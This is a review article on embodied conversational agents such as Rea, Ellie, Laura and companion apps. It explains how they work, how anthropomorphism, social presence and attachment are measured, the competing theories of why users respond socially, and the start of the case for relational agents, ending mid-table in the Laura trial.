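# Anthropomorphism and emotional attachment to embodied conversational agents: how users respond to lifelike digital characters

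## What embodied conversational agents are and how responses to them are measured

An embodied conversational agent, or "character" for short, is a computer program that talks with a person and shows a face or body on a screen or in virtual reality. Designers have made characters to coach people on exercise, interview patients, teach languages and keep people company. Researchers study whether users treat characters as people, which features lead them to do so, whether users become attached, and how that attachment affects their wellbeing.

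A stricter definition comes from Justine Cassell, whose group at MIT built Rea, a life-size estate agent on a projection screen. In *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, Cassell (2000) reserved the term for systems with the same properties as people in face-to-face conversation. Such systems recognise and produce both speech and body language. They also manage the conversation, for example by taking turns, giving feedback and repairing misunderstandings, and they signal its state while contributing something new. A talking cartoon that only recites text does not qualify, however lifelike it looks, and a product that hears its users but cannot see them nod or frown qualifies only in part. Later writers often use the term more loosely, for any character that converses and has a visible face or body.

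An avatar, by contrast, is a digital figure that a person controls. Companies and engineers often call computer-controlled characters avatars too, which is confusing because the two can look identical. Ellie, a virtual interviewer from the University of Southern California, has been controlled both by people and by software. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a stage of its development in which two hidden people controlled the figure, one choosing its words and the other its nods and expressions, while 140 participants believed they were talking to a machine. Engineers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up. In another study, the university recruited 239 adults and randomly told each of them that Ellie was either fully automated or under remote human control, according to the trade magazine MD+DI. The New Statesman (2014) reported that those who believed Ellie was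 automated said they were less afraid of being judged and tried less hard to make a good impression. Users' beliefs about who or what controls a character can therefore affect their responses, regardless of whether those beliefs are correct.

Characters differ in how they are embodied and what they are for. Laura, an exercise adviser from MIT in the early 2000s, was an animated woman on the user's home computer who spoke aloud for about ten minutes a day while the user picked replies from a menu. Ellie, an on-screen interviewer, talks with people for 15 to 25 minutes while sensors monitor them for signs of depression and post-traumatic stress. Replika, a companion app (a product sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support), combines text and voice chat with a customisable animated figure. xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime woman, to its chatbot Grok for paying subscribers in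 July 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025). Users must raise Ani's relationship level before it will turn sexual, according to Social Media Today. Project AVA is a 5.5-inch hologram for the desk. The gaming company Razer began taking reservations for it in January 2026 and planned to ship it later that year, according to Razer's *Meet Project AVA at CES 2026* (2026).

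### One exchange, step by step

Suppose Ellie asks how a participant has been feeling lately, and the participant answers, "Not good at all."

Speech recognition software first detects that someone is speaking and turns the sound into text. This was hard in Ellie's case because people answered with stories from their own lives, using unpredictable vocabulary. A camera also tracked the position of the participant's head and the strength of any smile. The system also has to work out whether the participant has finished speaking, which is difficult because a pause for thought sounds much like the end of a turn. *ConversAR* (2025), which describes two animated characters for language practice in augmented reality, avoided this problem by having learners hold down a trigger while they spoke.

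Next the system chooses a reply. The automated Ellie had about 100 fixed utterances, 60 of them main interview questions. Four classifiers labelled each answer: one for the kind of utterance, one for its positive or negative tone, one for expected small talk such as the name of a home city, and one for answers particular to a given question. Simple rules then selected the reply. In the example that DeVault and colleagues give, the participant took less than four seconds to say "Not good at all", so Ellie asked them to go on. The participant then talked about leaving prison and feeling that life had gone wrong. The tone classifier, which averaged dictionary scores for the words, labelled this answer negative, and Ellie said it was sorry. Both replies depended only on the length of the answer and the tone of its words, so choosing them required no understanding of what a prison is.

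The agent then has to speak its reply. Ellie played recordings, while most current systems synthesise speech from text. Systems generate lip movements from the sound, sometimes by very simple methods. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe Deskmate, software that puts a face on a commercial voice service. It measures features of the service's voice, such as loudness, computes how far the mouth should open, and smooths the movement. It does not recognise words. Even its facial expressions, such as "concerned", are based on the rhythm of the audio, so a user who sees sympathy in the face is responding to patterns in the sound. Gaze and blinking do not depend on the audio.

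Rea relied more on gaze and gesture. When it said that a house had a nice garden, its hands traced the garden's outline, with the most forceful part of the movement falling on the words "nice garden". Cassell argued that such timing matters down to about a fifth of a second, because a nod on the words "great job" means something different from a nod in a pause just before them. Rea's designers wrote the links between speech and movement by hand, whereas newer systems learn them from data. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a language model for speech that feeds a second model, which generates face and body movement from the audio of both speakers. Many earlier gesture generators needed the rest of the sentence before they could produce movement, so they could not be used in live conversation. *MIBURI* (Mughal, Dabral and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement and produced full-body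 gestures and facial expressions during speech. An agent's face also has to move appropriately while the agent is silent. *EmbodiedHead* (2026) presents a talking head with separate listening and speaking states, partly to stop the mouth from twitching while the user talks.

Conversation depends on turn-taking. Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues point out in *Conversation as a System Framework* that people keep a turn by looking away or leaving their hands raised, and that even a slight delay in answering can come across as disagreement or unwillingness to cooperate. Rea therefore nodded or murmured during the user's short pauses and gave up its turn when interrupted. At the end of its own turn it looked at the user, dropped its hands and raised its eyebrows.

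Language models have made the timing harder. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) built a virtual-reality character called Alex from separate services for speech recognition, reply generation and speech synthesis. Running all three took about 2.0 seconds on average, while English speakers typically leave a gap of about 0.24 seconds. Alex could fill the wait by tapping his fingers on the café table or folding his arms and looking around, which the 18 participants found more lifelike than a loading symbol above his head. Voice systems that listen and speak at the same time, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, address the delay more directly.

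### From scripts to language models

Early characters said what their designers had prepared. Rea had a sentence planner for describing houses, but its greetings and casual remarks came from an engine modelled on ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that spotted keywords and returned stock responses. Laura had 30 scripted conversations, one a day. It could store a fact, such as the user's liking for exercising with a friend, and mention it on a later day. Because users could only choose from a menu, the script had a fitting reply to every choice. But the scripts were repetitive, which most users noticed at some point in the month.

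Arora and colleagues cast Alex as the participant's childhood friend, visiting from university in California. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash composed each of his replies during the conversation, and the researchers' code only removed emojis and formatting marks before the text went to the speech synthesiser. Unlike Ellie, a character like this can respond to the content of a story about prison.

Experiments are also harder to interpret when the agent's replies depend on what the user says. If a face puts people at ease, they say more, the model answers differently, and the conversation is no longer the one they would have had with a voice alone. Hamada and Gu point out that comparing the two groups then measures the total effect of the face, including its effect on the conversation. Adjusting afterwards for how interesting the conversation was would undo the benefit of random assignment, since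 the face may have helped to make it interesting. Researchers can play everyone the same recording instead, but then participants are not conversing with the agent. Older studies controlled the words but used characters that understood very little.

### Four words for what a user feels

Take an imaginary user, Mara, who talks most evenings with a companion character on her phone.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human. Mara is anthropomorphising the character if she thinks it was hurt when she skipped Tuesday. The term applies whether she firmly believes this or only half-thinks it and might laugh at herself if anyone asked.

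Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. Mara has it if someone else seems to be in the kitchen during the call, and she tidies her hair without thinking before she switches on the screen. The feeling can come in the first minute and vanish when the character freezes. Virtual-reality researchers use "presence" alone for a different feeling, the sense of being in the virtual place, which an empty virtual room can produce.

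A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a media figure who does not know the person. The term would fit Mara exactly if she had only watched clips of the character online and grown fond of it. It fits her evening conversations less well, since the character answers her and may remember her job interview. Writers disagree about whether that amounts to knowing her, but many use the term for companion apps anyway.

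Attachment is more than fondness. An attached person stays close to a figure, turns to it in distress, draws security from it and suffers when separated from it. Mara would show attachment if she turned to the agent on her phone when her father went into hospital, felt steadier as a result, and was miserable during a week when the service was down.

These four can occur in almost any combination. Mara may feel strong social presence on the first evening and never open the app again, or she may become attached while sincerely insisting that the agent has no feelings. A study that measures one of the four has not measured the others, although titles and press reports often conflate them.

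### What the questionnaires and logs record

Researchers usually measure humanlikeness with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for use with robots. People rate the robot or character on five-point scales between opposite words, such as fake and natural, or machinelike and humanlike. The questionnaire covers anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Its anthropomorphism section mixes questions about movement with questions about mind. On the scale from unconscious to conscious, a user could rate a character as conscious because it blinks and follows her with its eyes, or because she believes it has experiences, so better animation alone can raise the score.

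Researchers often use the Working Alliance Inventory, a set of 36 statements from psychotherapy research, to study agents that act as coaches or therapists. It measures the bond between helper and client, their agreement on tasks and their agreement on goals. Laura's designers had to adapt it, adding "at least in the best way she can" to a statement about mutual understanding so that people who know computers do not really understand could still answer honestly. The total score can rise because a coach sets sensible targets, even if the user feels no more affection, so the bond subscale is the better measure of attachment. Because the inventory is designed for a helper and client with a job to do, it suits Laura much better than Ani.

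Loneliness scales, the best known being the UCLA Loneliness Scale, measure how often a person lacks companionship or feels left out. They are useful because they track changes in the user's life rather than responses to the character. But one UCLA item is about how often the respondent feels there are people to talk to, and Mara has to decide whether the character counts. If she counts it, her score improves even though she has no more contact with people than before. A single measurement also cannot show whether the app made her lonely or loneliness led her to the app.

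Behaviour seems to be more reliable evidence. The most common behavioural measure is self-disclosure, meaning that a person tells a partner personal information, thoughts or feelings. Researchers can count it in transcripts or ask people about it. In the study by DeVault and colleagues, 88% of those who talked with the automated Ellie agreed that they had been willing to share information, and 68% that they had shared a lot of personal information. These are self-reports, and the researchers themselves wanted more objective measures. Word counts can also mislead, because Ellie's rules prompted anyone who gave a short answer to say more, so some of the length came from the software. Laura's designers instead recorded how users said goodbye on the last day, when the menu offered both a plain goodbye and one telling Laura that the user would miss it. Choosing the warmer goodbye took no extra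 effort, though, and a polite person might do so out of habit.

Time spent is the easiest measure to collect but probably the hardest to interpret. An hour a night could mean that Mara enjoys the conversation, that she cannot stop, or that she has nobody else to talk to. Design choices also inflate it. Deskmate can show points and a count of consecutive days of use, though Hamada and Gu hide both in the version for experiments.

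Measures taken from the same people can also disagree. Only 27.5% of those who met the automated Ellie agreed that it was sensitive to their body language, yet they gave it an average rapport score of 75.4, close to the 74.4 that other participants gave a human interviewer in person. The three rounds of interviews used separate groups of volunteers who were not randomly assigned between them, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that Ellie matched a person. The results do show that people can report rapport with a character even when they rate its perception of them poorly.

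### Comparing studies, live and imagined

Because every questionnaire has its own scale, reviewers convert results to a common unit. The usual one is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread s₁ and s₂ within groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

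s = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

J is the correction, approximately:

J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]

The 140 people who met the version of Ellie under hidden human control gave it an average rapport score of 80.71, with a standard deviation of 12.10. The 91 who met the automated version gave it an average of 75.43, with a standard deviation of 11.71. The difference of 5.28 points is 0.44 of the pooled standard deviation, which is 11.95. The small-sample correction, J, is 0.997, so g is also 0.44. With ten people in each group, J would be 0.96 and g would be 0.42. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.44 puts about two thirds of the higher group above the average of the lower one. Because g doesn't reflect what the scale measured or how people came to be in their groups, a g of 0.44 for rapport isn't necessarily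 equivalent to a g of 0.44 for loneliness.

Studies also differ in whether participants actually talk to the character. In a live study they do, as the 18 people in the café did with Alex. In a vignette study they read or watch a scenario, such as an account of one of Mara's evenings, and report how they would feel in her place. Vignette studies are cheap, can reach hundreds of people in an afternoon and give everyone identical words, which live conversation with a language model cannot do. But participants are only predicting their reactions, and people who imagine talking to a machine may draw on their opinions about machines. Vignettes also leave out delays, misheard words and looks that arrive half a second late. These limitations may matter little for studying first impressions of a face, but they are severe for studying attachment, because a bond that takes weeks to form cannot develop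 during one short scenario.

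## Two explanations of why people respond socially to a digital character

People smile at digital characters, thank them and confide in them even though they know the characters are software. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that human cues such as language, a voice or a face trigger social habits before the user has time to think. The other is that the response depends on what the user believes about the character and needs from it. Both could be true of the same person at different moments, but they lead to different predictions about, for example, whether a notice reading "this is a machine" will change how the user responds.

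### Social habits triggered by human cues

The first explanation comes from a research programme called "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass of Stanford University began with his colleagues in the early 1990s. Nass and his colleagues took a published finding about how people treat each other, replaced "person" with "computer" and ran the experiment again. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 such studies of computers, television and pictures. They concluded that people respond to media automatically, much as they respond to real people and places.

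Reeves and Nass's best-known experiment is about politeness. A mayor who asks voters "How am I doing?" will hear kinder answers than a pollster who asks the same voters about the mayor. Reeves and Nass wanted to know whether people would also give kinder answers to a computer that asked about itself.

Researchers invited 22 people to a laboratory, one at a time, for a lesson on a NeXT computer. The computer had no face, voice or icon, and its black-and-white screen showed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one asked how much the participant already knew. Participants thought their answers affected what came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, marked it and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Finally, participants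 rated the session on 22 adjectives, including "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful". Half of them did so on the computer that had taught them, and half on another computer across the room.

Those who stayed at the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if politeness kept the more critical participants from giving low ratings. When the researchers later explained their prediction, every participant denied having softened an answer to be polite to a computer and said they were unlikely ever to do so.

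Reeves and Nass then replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, in case the position of the machines had caused the difference. People were again more critical on paper. In another variation, the computer taught by voice, and a different voice on a different computer asked some participants for their ratings. The pattern was the same, and the voices made people no more polite than text had.

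The original experiment was small, with 11 people in each group. The adjectives also overlap, since anyone who finds a lesson helpful will probably call it competent too, so 20 out of 22 is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. The variations also do not fully rule out a more mundane explanation, that people who answered on the same computer were looking at the screen where its praise for itself had just appeared, and this may have reminded them of the praise. Later attempts have had mixed results. Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, found the effect with a smart speaker, whereas FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed attempt with a robot.

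The theory also rests on founding experiments that tested responses other than politeness. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) summarises several of these, all with ordinary computers that had no face or body. People liked a computer better when it complimented them, even if they knew the compliments were random. They told a computer more intimate things about themselves if it had first given them information about itself. They rated a computer with a female voice as more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more competent on technology. In another of these studies, which Schneider describes, participants rated a computer's friendliness and performance more highly after simply being told that it was on their team.

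### An early experiment with a talking face

In 1996 Lee Sproull and colleagues published an experiment in which a computer presented career counselling interview questions either as text or through a talking face on the screen. The faces, one stern and one more pleasant, were computer-generated images with animated mouths. People who dealt with a talking face reported feeling less relaxed and less confident than those who read text. They also presented themselves more positively.

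People often behave this way in front of an interviewer, which suggests that a face can make a user feel observed. A 2003 experiment by Nicole Krämer and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants chose between a documentary about Albert Einstein, a James Bond film and the day's television listings, with the options presented by an on-screen character, a voice alone or plain text. More people picked the Einstein documentary when the character presented the options.

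The career interview also shows that a social response need not be pleasant. In an earlier study by the same group, people who answered questions spoken by a talking face spent more time on the questionnaire, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than people who read the questions. But those who saw the more expressive of two faces liked both the face and the experience less.

Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger describe both experiments in *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (2001). They found little sign of such effects when they added a researcher's photograph and chattier wording to a web survey of 3,047 people. A still photograph is a much weaker cue than a talking face, but they also raised a possible problem with the laboratory work: students who know they are in an experiment may look for clues about its purpose, while people filling in a survey at home have no reason to.

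### Why Reeves and Nass denied that users believe the machine is human

Reeves and Nass rejected the obvious explanation of these experiments, that users think there is somebody inside the computer. They had designed the politeness study with this objection in mind. All their participants used computers every day and many wrote their own programs, so they were among the people least likely to think that a computer has feelings. If politeness came from ignorance, this group should not have shown it.

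Reeves and Nass also considered whether participants were playing along, as an audience does at a play, or being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported doing either, but Reeves and Nass had a stronger argument against the politeness explanation. The participants who had used two computers all assumed that the same programmer was behind both. If they had wanted to spare the programmer's feelings, moving across the room to the other computer should have made no difference to their ratings.

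A later experiment by Shyam Sundar and Nass tested the programmer idea directly. As Schneider recounts, they told some participants that they would be dealing with a computer and others that they would be dealing with a programmer through the computer. The interaction was identical, yet the two groups responded differently. Supporters of the theory cite this as evidence that people do not normally have the programmer in mind. But a sentence of instruction also changed how people responded to the same cues, which fits poorly with a theory that explains social responses mainly by cues.

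In their 1996 book, Reeves and Nass used evolution to explain why people respond socially to a machine without believing it is human. For nearly all of the 200,000 years our species has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so a brain that treated every such thing as a person made few mistakes. They thought modern media engage these "old brains". People can override the response, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up. A frightened viewer can keep repeating that it's only a movie, for example, but this makes the plot difficult to follow.

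Nass and Moon (2000) put more weight on learning. They borrowed the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for behaviour in which a person notices a few familiar cues, follows a well-practised routine and ignores the rest of the situation. Politeness is such a routine. A question about how the lesson went triggers it, even when the question comes from a computer.

Learned habits seem the better explanation for at least some of the findings. People didn't evolve to associate male voices with knowledge of technology, so participants must have picked that up from their culture. Returning favours is another example. American users were more willing to help a computer that had helped them than to help a different one, while Japanese users extended the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand. People in both countries could still have inherited a tendency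 to treat talking things as people and learned the particular rules from their upbringing.

The refusal by Nass and his colleagues to call any of this anthropomorphism is partly a matter of definition. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a Stanford seminar, Nass (1992) used that word for what his experienced participants were doing. By 2000 he and Moon were reserving it for a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", a standard that hardly anyone in their experiments would have met. Under a broader definition that covers half-beliefs and passing impressions, some of the same people might well count. But Nass and his colleagues consistently denied that a considered belief about the machine causes the social behaviour.

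However, they relied on what participants said about themselves, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If people cannot tell what causes their own politeness, as Reeves and Nass argued, then their reports about make-believe and programmers are not very reliable. Participants might also have been embarrassed to admit that they had been nice to a computer.

A bigger difficulty, which Nass and Moon acknowledged, is that the theory does not specify when mindless behaviour will occur. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, collect cases in which it seems not to have occurred. Some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed how odd the situation was. Others seemed to have a different personality when they chatted with a chatbot than when they chatted with a person. In one experiment, cartoon characters made a computer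 seem more trustworthy and more socially attractive, but its flattery worked no better than with text alone.

### The threshold model: who the user thinks is in control

Jim Blascovich, a social psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied the question in virtual reality, where the same animated figure can represent a real person or a program. In the threshold model he and his colleagues published in 2002, users' social responses depend heavily on which of the two they believe is behind the figure.

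The central idea is what Blascovich called social verification, meaning the extent to which the user experiences the encounter as meaningful communication with someone. Two things contribute to it. One is agency, the degree to which the user believes that a person controls the figure. The other is behavioural realism, or how far the figure behaves as a person would. Blascovich drew the relationship as a graph, but it can also be put as an inequality. Social influence occurs when:

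V(a, r) ≥ T

Here a is believed human control, r is behavioural realism, V is the resulting social verification and T is the threshold. V rises with both a and r, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A crude cartoon figure can reach the threshold if the user thinks a friend is moving it. If the user thinks it is software, its behaviour has to be very realistic to reach the same threshold.

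The threshold is also low for automatic responses and higher for deliberate ones. Suppose that Mara, the imaginary companion-app user, puts on a headset and a virtual man lunges at her. She will probably flinch whether or not she thinks anyone is controlling him. But she is unlikely to lie awake wondering whether she offended him unless she believes a person controls him, or his behaviour is so convincing that she stops caring whether one does. In *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, Blascovich and Beall (2010) made the level of response one of four factors in a later version of the model. The others include the user's theory of mind about the figure and the realism of its communication.

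The second explanation can therefore account for the politeness experiment. If softening a rating is an automatic response with a low threshold, even a text-only computer may trigger it, and we can infer little from the result about more serious responses such as trust, shame or love.

Some early experiments fit the model. In virtual reality studies by Jeremy Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues, which von der Pütten and colleagues review, people kept a normal social distance from a computer-controlled figure only when its eyes followed them. Realistic gaze was apparently enough for this fairly automatic reaction. Crystal Hoyt, Blascovich and Kimberly Swinth (2003) gave people an unpractised task, which people tend to do worse with an audience. The virtual audience had this effect when participants thought people controlled it, but not when they thought a computer did. However, an audience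 should also improve performance on a well-practised task, and that did not happen.

Outside virtual reality, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had people talk with an interviewer, which was a recorded voice on an ordinary computer. Participants who believed the interviewer was human smiled more and filled more of the silences than those who believed it was an artificial intelligence. Yet the two groups rated the interviewer about equally and reported similar feelings. Smiling at a voice that cannot see you is presumably not deliberate, so it is a little hard to reconcile the model with the finding that belief affected the smiles but not the ratings.

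The model is also hard to refute because it does not define in advance how realistic a character must be to reach the threshold, or exactly which responses count as automatic. When people respond the same way whether they believe a person or software controls the character, the model's defenders can reply that the character was already realistic enough, or that the response was automatic. A fair test therefore has to vary belief and realism in the same experiment and measure whether realism matters more for people who think they are dealing with software.

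### The three-factor theory: what the user knows and needs

The threshold model concerns beliefs about control. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a broader theory of anthropomorphism, which covers anything from storm clouds to gods. It uses three factors to explain why the same person anthropomorphises at some times and not others.

The first is knowledge of humans. People know firsthand only what it is like to be human, so human experience is the easiest model to apply to something unfamiliar. If Mara's character goes quiet, she thinks it is sulking before she thinks about servers. She may correct that first guess if she knows how such systems work and makes the effort to apply that knowledge. Children know less about how nonhuman things work, and Epley and his colleagues argued that they are more likely than adults to see a cloud as angry or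 the sun as happy.

The second factor is the need to predict. People want to understand and control what is around them, and attributing intentions to a thing can help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by thinking about its circuits, but a player who assumes that it wants to win will often guess correctly. The need to predict is greatest when a thing matters to the user and behaves unpredictably. Users have little reason to wonder what a character wants if it always gives the same reply to the same question, but they might wonder if it surprises them.

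The third is the need for company. People who lack human connection may look for it elsewhere and find humanlike qualities where others would see none. Lombard and Xu note that, on this theory, people with a stronger desire for social contact are more likely to perceive a social being when they use technology. They add that attachment styles, people's habitual ways of relating to those they are close to, should also matter.

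Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tested this third factor in 2008 with Scott Akalis. In one study, people read descriptions of gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that its owner has to get up and chase. Lonelier people were more inclined to say the gadgets had minds, intentions and feelings. This is only a correlation, so something else about lonely people could explain it.

The researchers therefore tried to make people feel lonely. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire and received a bogus forecast of their future, supposedly based on their answers. Some read that they would end up alone, and others that they would have rewarding relationships all their lives. The researchers then asked about belief in supernatural beings such as ghosts, angels, the devil and God. Those who had read that they would end up alone reported stronger belief. In another experiment, participants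 watched a film clip and then chose words to describe a pet. Those who had watched a clip meant to make them feel isolated were more likely to choose words such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic" than those who had watched a frightening clip.

Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence that loneliness can cause anthropomorphism, and the frightening clip makes it less likely that any bad mood would have the same effect. But none of the participants talked with a digital character. They judged gadgets from a description, spirits, and animals, which can in fact be affectionate. A few minutes of gloom about the future is also a poor substitute for years of loneliness. So the experiments support the principle that needs affect how people see nonhuman things, but they don't show how much this matters once a character is talking.

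### Changing the description and leaving the machine alone

If beliefs shape the response, then describing a system differently should change how people perceive it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, run in November 2024 and August 2025 and reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Participants were American adults without specialised knowledge of computing or AI. Most of them watched a video and none conversed with a character, so the results concern opinions about language models in general.

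In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 470 participants to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and basic account of how language models learn from data, but differed in one section. In that section, the "machine" video explained how the models produce text, the "tool" video covered the tasks they are good for, and the "companion" video presented the models as potential social partners with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

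The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The change was uneven across types of capacity:

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video did not raise the physiological ratings, so the people who saw it were not simply giving higher ratings to everything. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the video mentioned, so people also went beyond what it had told them. The machine and tool videos did not measurably lower the ratings, perhaps because people who saw no video already rated most emotional and physiological capacities near the bottom of the scale.

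Five minutes of video made people a little less sure that language models lack feelings, but the average for emotional capacities was still very low, at 2.15. Seeing the models as more humanlike also did not make people trust them more. Trust in their output was lower after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77).

The second experiment, nine months later, repeated the comparison with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect. Overall ratings of the cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, which might reflect greater familiarity with the technology. Participants also answered eight factual questions using written answers from a fictitious language model called Theta, some of which were self-contradictory. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already worked with these answers gave lower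 cognitive ratings than people who had not (5.41 versus 5.83). That fits the three-factor theory fairly well, since people who learn about a thing should rely less on humans as a model for it, although the contradictions could also have lowered participants' opinion of Theta's reasoning.

Participants went along with Theta's answer about three quarters of the time, and the video made no overall difference (77% after the companion video and 75% after the machine video). When Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video were somewhat more likely than the others to reject its answer.

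So the companion description changed people's beliefs but barely changed this behaviour. That may give some support to the view that social responses are automatic habits. But agreeing with a stranger's answer about scuba diving is hardly a social act, and people can think that a friend has a rich inner life without trusting the friend's knowledge of geography. The experiment shows that a description can affect how much mind people see in a language model, but not whether they would then treat a talking character differently.

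### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations disagree most about what happens when only the user's belief changes. If all users see a character with the same words and movements, but half are told that a person is controlling it, the two explanations predict different results. If cues trigger social habits, both halves should respond alike. On the threshold model, those who believe a person is in control should respond more strongly, especially if the character is stiff and unresponsive. Von der Pütten and colleagues tested this with an on-screen listener and found that belief made hardly any difference. However, people felt less judged by the virtual interviewer Ellie when they thought it was automated, which supports the threshold model.

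Varying a character's realism does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because supporters of both now expect realism to matter. Nass and Moon allowed that a computer with more human characteristics is more likely to elicit social behaviour, even though adding a voice to the politeness experiment had made no difference. The explanations differ over which users realism should affect. If social cues cause the responses, more natural nods and glances should make all users respond more socially. According to the threshold model, they should matter mostly to users who think they are talking with software, because those who believe they are talking with a person need little realism to respond socially.

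Differences between users should be a better test of the two explanations. Reeves and Nass thought everyone responds socially, including technology experts. The three-factor theory implies that a lonely user will see more humanity in the same character than a user with a full social life, and that people who build such systems will see less than people who don't. The early evidence on expertise weighs against this last prediction. Lombard and Xu cite a study in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, though they also cite one in which analytical people were less susceptible than intuitive ones.

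Studying tired or distracted people, on the other hand, would do little to show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same expectation. Reeves and Nass expected distracted people to treat media more socially because it takes effort to remember that the thing is not real. Under the three-factor theory, they should do so because correcting a first, human-centred guess also takes effort.

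Lombard and Xu have proposed a way to keep both explanations. In their view, people respond mindlessly to a technology with many strong human cues, such as a face, gaze, gestures and a human-sounding voice. When people see humanity in something with few cues, such as a cherished car, they do so more deliberately. An embodied conversational agent would belong in the first group. The founding experiment is harder to place, because the NeXT computer had only text, which Lombard and Xu class as a weak cue, yet its users' politeness is the standard example of a mindless response. Lombard and Xu could reply that the computer's questions and feedback made it interactive, which they think can be enough by itself to produce such a response.

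The explanations also differ on whether behaviour should change along with beliefs. If Mara says goodnight to her character out of habit, she can do so while sincerely denying that it has feelings, and a better understanding of language models will not stop her. If she does it because of her beliefs and her loneliness, she should do it less often once she learns how the system works or has someone else to say goodnight to.

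## The case for building characters that form bonds with users

People may respond socially to a talking character whether or not its designers intend it, and researchers who build characters for health and care mostly want this response. They expect patients who feel a bond with a character to tell it more, return to it more often and follow its advice more closely, as patients do with a doctor they like. On this view, the bond is part of the treatment, so designers should plan it as carefully as the medical content.

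Bickmore and Picard make the fullest early argument in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, which also reports the trial of the exercise coach Laura. Drawing on research about human helpers, they argue that a computer needs a helper's social skills to do a helper's job. In studies of psychotherapy, patients with a stronger working alliance tend to drink less, stay in treatment longer and take their medication more reliably. Some researchers think the relationship between patient and therapist explains why very different therapies work about equally well. In surveys of 1,200 customers, people who expected to see the same service provider again trusted that provider more and were more willing to recommend them. Bickmore and Picard's example of a character without social skills is Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip, which interrupted people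 at work, ignored their annoyance, and winked and danced when they dismissed it.

The argument has weak points even when applied only to people. Much of the evidence on therapy is correlational, and patients may think well of their therapist because they are getting better. Bickmore and Picard also cite a theory of persuasion that does not fit their plan well. It holds that liking and trusting a speaker sways people mainly on matters of little personal importance, and few patients would consider their heart medicine unimportant.

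The idea nevertheless became a research programme. In the talk *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore (2008) said the reason for building "relational agents" was that the alliance affects patients' satisfaction, adherence and outcomes. His Relational Agents Group at Northeastern University uses that term for programs designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with users, so they must remember past conversations.

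### Planning small talk

Rea, the life-size estate agent, had a planner that decided when to make small talk and when to discuss business. The planner continually estimated how much Rea and the user knew about each other, how personal their conversation had become and how like-minded they seemed. It also treated some topics as more threatening than others, and rated money as much more threatening than the weather. If Rea needed to ask about the user's finances and the estimate of closeness was too low, the planner started with small talk and moved gradually towards the question.

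Thirty-one people talked with Rea while a hidden person controlled it. Small talk increased trust in Rea among extroverts but had no effect on introverts.

Laura followed a fixed timetable instead. Alliances with human therapists seem to level off at about the seventh session, so Bickmore and Picard phased in Laura's relationship-building behaviour over its first seven conversations. This version of Laura addressed the user as a friend would. It joked, chatted about things like school and the weather, asked how the user was feeling and offered sympathy if the answer was "not so great". It talked about how they were getting on, and before saying goodbye it asked when they could meet again. It also appeared closer on the screen, and the designers adjusted how often it nodded, gestured and looked away.

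A plain version built for comparison discussed the same progress, obstacles and educational material, but it was more formal, stood further back, and left out the jokes, small talk and sympathy.

### Laura's month-long trial

Bickmore and Picard recruited adults who wanted to exercise more and had a computer at home. They randomly assigned 101 of them to the relational Laura, the plain Laura or no character at all. Everyone wore a pedometer, recorded their activity, saw charts of their progress and could read pages about walking. People in the two Laura groups also had a daily conversation with the character for 30 days. The researchers measured exercise again two weeks after the conversations ended. Eighty-nine people completed the month, and 84 completed the follow-up.

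| Measure | No character | Plain Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
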